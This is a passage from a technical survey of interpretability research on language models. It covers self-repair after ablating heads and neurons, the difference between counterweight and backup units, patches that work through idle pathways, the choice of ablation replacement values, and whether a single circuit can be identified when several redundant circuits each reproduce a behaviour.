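Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, removing individual heads instead of whole layers. They defined it as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

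Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single explanation was unlikely and identified two mechanisms.

The first is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller. If the new scale is S′ and no other unit responds, then

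change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss without any backup switching on or any opposing unit weakening. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough indication.

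The second mechanism is anti-erasure, in which a neuron that was cancelling part of a head's output cancels less of it when the head is removed. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, researchers removed a head just before the last MLP layer and picked out the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron usually had a negative effect on the correct token before the removal and a less negative effect after it.

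A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda also give some evidence for real backups. On other kinds of text, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small sometimes move names without any ablation. They also begin to do so when given the residual stream that the original name movers read. From this, Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that later heads do not move the name if an earlier one already has. They note that some heads, such as induction heads, do not seem to have replacements of this kind.

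### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair has a single explanation: later units respond to an earlier unit in fixed proportion, whether or not anyone ablates it. Removing the earlier unit completely shows only one point of that response, so it cannot distinguish a gradual change from a switch.

Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

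The dose λ measures how much of the core's true-or-false signal is left. If the core has activation a on the statement shown and a′ on its partner, then

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the activation from the partner statement. At λ = 0 it is halfway between these two activations and carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

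An ordinary ablation that sets the core to v therefore gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.67, which reverses the signal and amplifies it. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +1.67, which amplifies the signal without reversing it.

Average values can also give extreme doses when the two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with absolute values as high as 5.1. Replacing the activation with one from a random prompt gives a random dose, so a fixed response could look noisy. This may account for some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found.

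### Measuring a later unit's response

To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues use one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to dose λ and record the margin for the right verdict.
2. They run the partner statement with its core set equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and record the later unit's activation.
3. They return to the first statement, keep the core at dose λ, give the later unit the activation from step 2, and record the margin again.
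4. They subtract the second margin from the first.

The result, E(λ), is positive if the later unit supports the right verdict at that dose and negative if it opposes it. This is a total effect, so it includes what the unit does through other units. Ahmad and colleagues propose that it follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, called own, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal. True and false statements have separate intercepts. The slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit is a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

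The later units were chosen from the weights alone, for outputs that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". The core could affect 81 of these units, and 68 of those had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

In the intact model, one Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" lowered the margin by 2.1, summed over true and false statements. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal, the neuron's contribution rose past zero to +3.9. It supported the right verdict at those doses because it still opposed the core, which was now promoting the wrong verdict. Normalisation cannot explain this change of sign, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation accounts for at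 most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

The same units responded in the base models, before instruction tuning, so pretraining must have produced the effect. Units with steeper slopes also tended to have input weights that more closely matched the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but the weights did not predict the slope's sign.

### How straight the lines are

The test behind the figure of 68 out of 81 only checks whether the slope differs from zero, so it does not establish that the responses are linear. Suppose a backup contributes 0 at λ = 1 and 2 at both λ = 0 and λ = −1. It has switched on, but a line fitted to these three points still has a slope of −1.

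The evidence for straight lines comes from doses left out of the fits. Each line was fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested at λ = ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. This makes a sudden switch at one shared dose unlikely. The responses are not perfectly straight, since a curve through the same three points had about one-sixth the squared error, but the added curvature hardly changed the slopes. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

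Each tested value is also an average over hundreds of statements. If a backup switches on at a different dose for each statement, its average response can still rise smoothly. This could happen because λ is relative to the difference between two activations, so a unit that switches on at one fixed level of the core's activation would do so at different values of λ on different statements.

### What a negative slope means

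Even a perfectly straight line does not show that a unit was opposing the answer in the intact model. The next table shows four units that could each replace 2 of the 3 that P contributes. P contributes 3λ, which is zero at λ = 0.

| Second unit | λ = 1 (intact) | λ = ½ | λ = 0 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing counterweight | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2λ |
| Gradual backup, silent at first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 2λ |
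| Backup that already helps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 − 2λ |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 2 | None |

Three of the four units have a slope of −2, so Ahmad and colleagues would call all three counterweights. But only the unit in the first row opposes the answer in the intact network. We also need the intercept to tell these units apart.

In the intact model (λ = 1), 27 of the 34 counterweights in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral oppose the right verdict, since their intercept and slope add up to a negative contribution. The other seven support the verdict or contribute almost nothing. In Llama, most of the contributions are too close to zero to matter much. One Mistral neuron has a fitted contribution of 0.095 − 0.093λ, averaged over true and false statements. Its contribution rises from 0.002 in the intact model to 0.095 when the core's signal is gone, as a gradual backup's would.

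Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases a response already built into the model instead of recruiting a new one. This is also true of the backup network, where B = X AND NOT A. A's weight into B is always −1, and ablating A releases B from that suppression without changing any weights. The backup network is still a case of preemption, because B was off in the original run. A fixed connection therefore does not rule out preemption, which depends on whether the second unit was contributing to the output before the ablation.

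### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the Mary and John task. They used two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and measured ten heads in later layers. Here, they counted a head as following the law only if its response was roughly linear as well as reliably different from zero. Seven heads followed the law, all with negative slopes.

| Head | Role, as Ahmad and colleagues label it | Slope |
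|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Five of the seven heads are therefore labeled backups. Two more backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The tenth head, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response because it was also reacting to head 10.7. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the response became linear.

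The copy-suppression head has the largest slope and is a counterweight in the ordinary sense. The backups, as a group, already support the correct name in the intact model and support it more without the name movers, so they resemble the backup that already helps rather than the standing counterweight. Gong and colleagues also found, using conditional co-ablation, that these heads mattered more once the name movers were gone, whereas a pure counterweight would matter less.

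The backups were already making the right name more likely before the name movers were removed, just as Billy pushes the heavy box along with Suzy. Calling the backups counterweights correctly describes how they respond to the name movers, but wrongly suggests that they were making the right name less likely.

The results for individual heads also depend somewhat on whether the fits include the intact run. When Ahmad and colleagues left it out, two of the heads no longer passed the test, and a head that the core cannot affect began to pass.

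### Layers that correct the layer before

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, give evidence of opposition without removing anything. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

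In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, the pattern was absent early in training and had appeared by 21% of the way through. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model's layers and most frequent on tokens that depend on context, such as numbers, dates and punctuation.

To check that the next layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output. The next layer's opposition changed nearly linearly with the size of that output, growing when they doubled it and weakening when they shrank it. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output. A layer can therefore oppose another in normal operation and partly replace it after an ablation. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in an unusual state, and that the replacement may come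 from a separate mechanism.

The correction is selective. An analysis of how a layer responds to small changes in its input found that the layer cancelled some parts of the earlier layer's output almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

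These results suggest that standing opposition is common, but they do not explain the best-studied backups, which are in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern. The measurements also compare whole layers across all directions in the residual stream, so they do not show whether a layer was opposing the model's answer or something unrelated to it.

### What the accounts of causation imply

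The next table applies the five accounts to the two networks from the start of this section. For sufficiency, all units are off on the corrupted input, and we restore only P. For probability-raising, the table gives Shapley values, which we compute by adding and removing P and the second unit.

| Account | Measurement | Counterweight network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Loss from removing P | 1 | 1 |
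| Dependence with other units held fixed | Loss from removing P with the second unit frozen | 3 | 3 |
| Sufficiency | Gain from denoising P | 1 | 3 |
| Probability-raising | Shapley values of P and the second unit | 2 and −1 | 2 and 1 |
| Production | Direct credit for P and the second unit | 3 and −2 | 3 and 0 |

Neither dependence account distinguishes the two networks. If the outcome is that the model prefers the right answer, removing P alone does not change it in either network. Removing P while the second unit is frozen reduces the margin to zero, which eliminates the preference, so Halpern's definition counts P as a cause in both.

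Denoising does distinguish the two networks. Restoring P in the counterweight network also restores the opposition to P, so the net gain is 1. In the backup network, B stays off because the corrupted input doesn't activate it, so the gain is 3. If denoising a unit raises the output much more than noising it lowers the output, the unit may therefore have a backup. If the two effects are equal, a counterweight is a better explanation. This comparison can fail in a real model, where the corrupted prompt may activate other units.

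Shapley values give the counterweight negative credit and the backup positive credit, even though the backup wrote nothing. Production distinguishes the two cases most directly, since it records −2 for the counterweight and 0 for the backup. If we then trace the counterweight's −2 back to P, P's total credit falls from 3 to 1, which matches the ablation result. In the backup network, P's total credit stays at 3.

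If a backup unit already helps before the other unit is removed, both get credit under a production account of causation, in proportion to what each wrote. Researchers would be wrong to treat such a backup as a pure spare or to credit it with everything it contributes after the ablation.

### A test that could decide

The evidence for standing opposition is strongest for late MLP layers, the copy-suppression head and many of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues selected. Standing opposition is less well supported as a general explanation of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false verdicts and one task with names, and chose units whose outputs had a recognisable meaning or that were already part of a known circuit. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the main units they examined restored only 6–11% of the margin lost to the intervention. They acknowledge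 that their results do not rule out units that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

A better test would start with every unit whose contribution changes after the removal, whatever its output means. On each prompt, researchers would record each unit's contribution in the intact model, then scale the removed unit's signal by λ, lowering λ in small steps from 1 to 0. A counterweight's contribution would start below zero and rise steadily. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay near zero and then jump, possibly at a different λ on each prompt. A gradual backup's contribution would start at or above zero and rise from the first step.

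The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a good place to start because Gong and colleagues have measured their combined contribution and Ahmad and colleagues have measured several of their slopes. Measuring each head's contribution and slope on single prompts would show which were on standby, which already contributed to the answer, and whether any opposed it.

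## Whether an intervention reveals a pathway or activates an unused one

Most methods for finding redundant causes put a network into states that it may never enter on its own. Conditional co-ablation, for example, removes the name movers before looking for their backups. If the output then changes, it may have done so through a pathway that played no part in the original output. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether an idle pathway belongs in the explanation.

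### A patch that works through an idle unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation in only one direction. An activation is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a feature may correspond to a direction in that space. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

patched activation = target + (s − t)v

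where s and t measure how far the source and target activations extend along v. The source prompt supplies the new value and the target prompt receives it.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but never varies.

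Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Then (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0) for the target and (5, 0) for the source. We patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The source and target projections onto v differ by s − t = 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2) to the target, giving (3, 2). h₂ now has a value that no input produces, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃.

| What we patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
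|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The diagonal patch works because h₁ supplies the difference between the two inputs and h₂ supplies the influence on the output.

Halpern's 2015 definition does not exclude this. It restricts the frozen units to their actual values, but the candidate cause can take any value in its range. If h₂'s range includes 2, then h₂ being 0 is a cause of the output being 1. To avoid this result, we have to limit each unit to values that some input produces.

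Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They looked for a direction that represents which name comes first. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. They applied it to the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

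| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the second row covers the part that the name movers' queries can read. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The MLP has many such directions because it has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the stream. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in any MLP layer between two units that communicate through the residual stream. They found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

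### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test in the second row of the table would also reject a direction that the network uses. In the three-unit network, the readable part of the h₃ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, one-fifth of the full effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion too.

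The same calculation for the diagonal gives 2.6, or two-fifths of the full effect, so in this network the test ranks the idle pathway above the real one. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the readable part to length 1, which makes the output 5 for both directions. The network has only one output, so the readable parts of all directions lie along the same line and become the same patch after rescaling. Wu and colleagues, who point out the rescaling, think it makes the problem worse, but here it produces a tie. The test therefore cannot identify the real pathway in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative for an MLP that outputs 768 numbers.

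Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in directions that don't affect later units, so a direction can include such a component and still describe how the network works. They add that copying x can also be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. On this view, the patch separates two contributions that normally cancel.

Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels for the directions are artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes of its hidden space swaps the directions' roles. They think cancelling contributions are unlikely to be common in GPT-2, and they cite the experiment with random weights. That experiment is good evidence for their view, because patching a random layer still succeeds even though the layer has learned nothing about the order of names.

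Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. They note that the MLP patch made the model prefer the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, and that a large percentage drop in the margin can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But the average margin here was about 3.5, so a 46.7% drop, to roughly 1.9, would not be trivial. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more serious. That experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction might not work for any other facts.

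### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, extend the concern to interventions in general. Combining two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They observed divergence from natural activations with DAS, with patches that add the difference between two class averages, and with activations rebuilt from learned features.

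Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For instance, a patch may change the size of a value but not its sign, when the later layers respond only to the sign. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour in contexts the researcher did not test. The harm also depends on the claim, since activating a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but not a claim that the patch can control the output.

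The main example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the total activation of three units is positive. Each class has two inputs. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to a class-B input.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
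| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The second works through unit 1, as the first A input does. An experimenter who recorded only the class would see no difference between the two patches.

Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a signal from the context. In the intact network, a signal below 1 never leads to class C. After the first patch, a signal of just over 0.75 is enough, because unit 3 also contributes to C. The patch would therefore look successful in some contexts and have an unexpected effect in others.

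To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty also helped directions learned on one set of classes work on another. They acknowledge that the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not remove it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

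### How often patches use hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways, silent on every test prompt, to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. By switching the pathways off, they could identify exactly which successful patches had relied on them. The tasks included continuing sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she" and making verbs agree with their subjects.

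On the pronoun task, distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect patches that had succeeded through a hidden pathway. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, because these patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. A penalty on distance at the patched location, like the one Grant and colleagues propose, may therefore miss many of the harmful cases.

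Liu and Chen did better by limiting each later neuron to the range it has when the model naturally gives the same answer, then measuring how much of the margin disappeared. This method scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

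Optimised patches were especially likely to use the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successes used these pathways when they involved out-of-range neurons. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the check caught at most 2.6% of cases in which the planted pathway stayed within normal ranges. The low rate also does not contradict Makelov and colleagues' result, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as less prone to the problem than MLP activations. The one exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of DAS's 154 successes on verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons when Liu and Chen barred it from the main directions it would otherwise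 use.

### Which value should replace an activation

Ablation has a similar problem, because the replacement value can distort the computation of the units that receive it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false or contradictory information. They compare three replacements (zero, the mean activation, and an activation resampled from another random input) with an optimal constant, which they find by using gradient descent to minimise the damage to the model's predictions.

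Replacing a unit's output with zero, its mean, a resampled value or the optimal constant deletes the same information, because none of these depends on the current input. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of a typical unit's measured importance under the other three methods was therefore due to spoofing.

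None of the replacements is guaranteed to leave the network in a natural state. In Grant and colleagues' example, even the average of the two class-A inputs has a total of 0, so the network does not assign it to class A. A resampled activation is natural by itself but may conflict with the rest of the network. The optimal constant minimises the damage from such conflicts, but any given input may not produce it, and possibly none does.

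Redundancy is still a problem when we avoid spoofing. Suppose we ablate A in the backup network and X is on for 60% of inputs. As before, each unit comes on if its weighted input exceeds 0.5.

| Replacement for A | Y when X = 1 | Y when X = 0 | Share of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean (0.6) | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Resampled (1 in 60% of runs) | 1 | 0 or 1 | 24% |
| Optimal (0) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

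All the errors occur at X = 0, when the replacement wrongly turns on D. None of the methods shows that A produced the output at X = 1. Optimal ablation uses zero as the replacement value because the backup can then take over whenever it is needed. This correctly measures how well the model could have done without the unit, which is what Li and Janson asked, but it does not show what the unit did.

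How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of grammar in language models, compared the drops in performance from zero and mean ablation. The drops had correlations of 0.988–0.999 in five models, whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Much of the evidence about backups comes from GPT-2, so those results may be unusually sensitive to the replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues treat the different replacements as different doses of one intervention.

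If suitable pairs of prompts exist, patching from a nearly identical prompt is a good alternative. Li and Janson found that it ranked units similarly to optimal ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

### Whether an idle backup belongs in the explanation

In the backup network, accounts of actual causation exclude B, which is off when X = 1. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion includes it, because B keeps Y on if we remove A and D.

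The argument for leaving B out is that it contributed nothing to this output. It is also hard to know where to stop if we include every part that could have produced the output, because even an MLP with random weights can change the answer with a suitable patch.

The case for including B is that leaving it out leads to false predictions. Someone who knew only about A and D would expect removing A to turn Y off. B also comes on by itself when A fails, unlike the idle unit h₂ in Makelov and colleagues' example, which stays at 0 until a researcher sets it to something else. A completeness test that only removes units and lets the others respond can therefore include B and exclude h₂.

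*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* proposes a test of completeness that does not do this. The test restores the clean activations of everything outside the circuit while the circuit stays corrupted. If the behaviour returns, the circuit is incomplete. In the two-copy network, a circuit containing only A fails because B's clean activation is 1. In the backup network, the circuit of A and D passes because B's clean activation is 0. This test gives the same result for the backup as the accounts of actual causation.

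Whether to include B depends on what the explanation is for. We should leave it out when explaining why Y was on in this run. To predict the effect of an edit, we need to include whatever that edit would activate. In the backup network, we should therefore include B as a possible source of the output if we plan to remove A, but not if we plan to remove D, because A would still keep B off.

An edit can also succeed through a pathway the model was not using. ROME changes a single fact by editing the output weights of one MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, ROME closely resembles a patch along a direction that works only with its unreadable part. This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not store it. ROME's success is not evidence of where the fact was stored, though the edit is just as useful.

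To check that a behaviour is gone, we need to look for every backup, including those that were idle before. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied edited models that return to the original fact under some prompts. It examined six later attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME. For four of them, the original answer was still among the top five tokens decoded from vectors extracted from the head in 51–64% of cases. ROME had changed an MLP layer, so the old answer survived in a different part of the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly concludes that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, suppress redundant pathways to a fact without erasing them.

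A removed fact can also partly return after later edits. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B and then erased two unrelated concepts. The model's loss on the fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after the first erasure, then fell to 5.21 after the second and 4.85 after the third. The probability of the right answer dropped from 95% to about 0.01%, then recovered to 0.8%. The study attributes the recovery to connections between the erased region and its neighbours, but does not establish that a separate backup took over. A removal that passes a test may therefore fail it after another edit, so the test needs repeating.

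Removing a circuit does not always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then repeated the search with the same prompts and measure and found almost nothing in any of the models. Because the search looked for compact circuits, it could have missed a backup spread across many connections.

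## Whether one set of units is the right answer when several suffice

Interpretability papers usually present one circuit for each behaviour. But if several sets of units can each produce the behaviour, a search may return any of them, and a test they all pass gives no reason to prefer one. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the evidence can single out one answer. The November 2026 revision of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that the standard test of a circuit cannot single out one circuit in the two-copy network.

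The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Choosing between the two copies

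The candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run one, we set every unit outside it to 0 and compare its output with the full network's. The proof has three steps:

1. Faithfulness leaves a three-way tie. With {A}, B is 0, so Y = A = X, which is right for both inputs. The same is true of {B}, and {A, B} is the intact network. Only the empty circuit fails, because it gives Y = 0 even when X = 1.
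2. Asking for the smallest faithful circuit still leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping the two units does not change the network, so any preference that treats them alike must score them equally.
3. Adding single-unit interventions singles out {A, B}. The circuit must now also predict what the full network does when someone sets A or B to a chosen value. A circuit that omits a unit predicts that setting it has no effect.

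The table gives Y under each intervention.

| Intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

{A} is wrong in two rows. It predicts that setting A to 0 always turns Y off, but B still copies X. It also predicts that setting B to 1 does nothing, but this turns Y on. {B} is wrong in the same way, with the units swapped. The proof uses the rows that set a unit to 1, but the rows that set a unit to 0 would also work. Those rows amount to Wang and colleagues' completeness test with a single unit removed.

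If some circuit meets every requirement exactly, adding requirements can only reduce the number of circuits that do so. Researchers therefore cannot make a circuit identifiable by dropping requirements.

However, {A, B} contains every internal unit of this network, and a full network always predicts its own behaviour correctly. In a language model, enough interventions might favour a circuit that includes almost the whole model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that people can follow only a few interacting parts, and that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

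Under the same procedure, four circuits in the backup network are faithful: {B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. {B} is faithful on its own because setting A to 0 switches B on. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would return only B, the backup, even though it is off in every ordinary run.

Single-unit interventions rule out {B}, which wrongly predicts that Y stays on when we set D to 0. They also rule out {A, D} and {B, D}, leaving {A, B, D}. This set correctly lists the units that can carry the behaviour, but it includes B, which did not cause the output. An identifiable answer can therefore differ from the list of actual causes.

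### Weak evidence and real redundancy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. One is underspecification, where the observations are too weak to choose between them. For example, someone can alter an image so that a classifier's output stays the same while a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered changes completely. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for instance by requiring simpler ones.

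In overdetermination, the network actually contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the output, so requiring a simpler explanation may discard a real cause, as when it reduces {A, B} to {A}. The remedy is to consider more interventions. According to the paper, underspecification mainly affects methods that make predictions from activations, while overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery.

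Several circuits can pass the same faithfulness test either because the network is overdetermined or because the test is too easy. Finding several faithful circuits therefore does not show that the network is overdetermined.

### Two circuits that share few edges

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard trained networks on toy tasks, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Many incompatible circuits remained even when circuits had to be both faithful and minimal. Searching for units that implement a proposed algorithm did not give unique answers either, and random networks also yielded explanations.

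Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They used gradient descent to choose which edges to keep and set the others to zero. The objective rewarded circuits that had few edges, could do the task, and left the rest of the model unable to do it when removed. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

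On the Mary and John task, the researchers found two circuits that each chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500. The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. On the other tasks, pairs of circuits shared between 5.1% and 11.0%. The researchers call these overlaps close to chance, but two random circuits of the same sizes as the Mary and John pair would share only about 46 edges.

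When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the smaller circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the rest of the model still contained 93% of the other circuit's edges. In the two-copy network, by contrast, removing A leaves B working. The other GPT-2 circuit may have needed the edges it shared with the removed one, or the model's remaining edges may have interfered with it. Either way, a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may not work as a backup inside the model.

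They also ran the search 20 times and found that only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, which they interpret as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and a core of 11 edges was enough for over 90% accuracy.

### A three-edge circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted a three-edge circuit from that core, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The circuit runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

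Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model. In this circuit it probably leads to the right answer because it has no edges into its queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses the names it attends to would lower "John" more.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, so no single edge is necessary. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already break it.

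When the search could not use any of the three edges, it found no good circuit for the full task. It found good circuits when the researchers separated prompts that introduce "Mary" first from those that introduce "John" first. Whether the three edges seem essential therefore depends on which prompts are grouped as one task.

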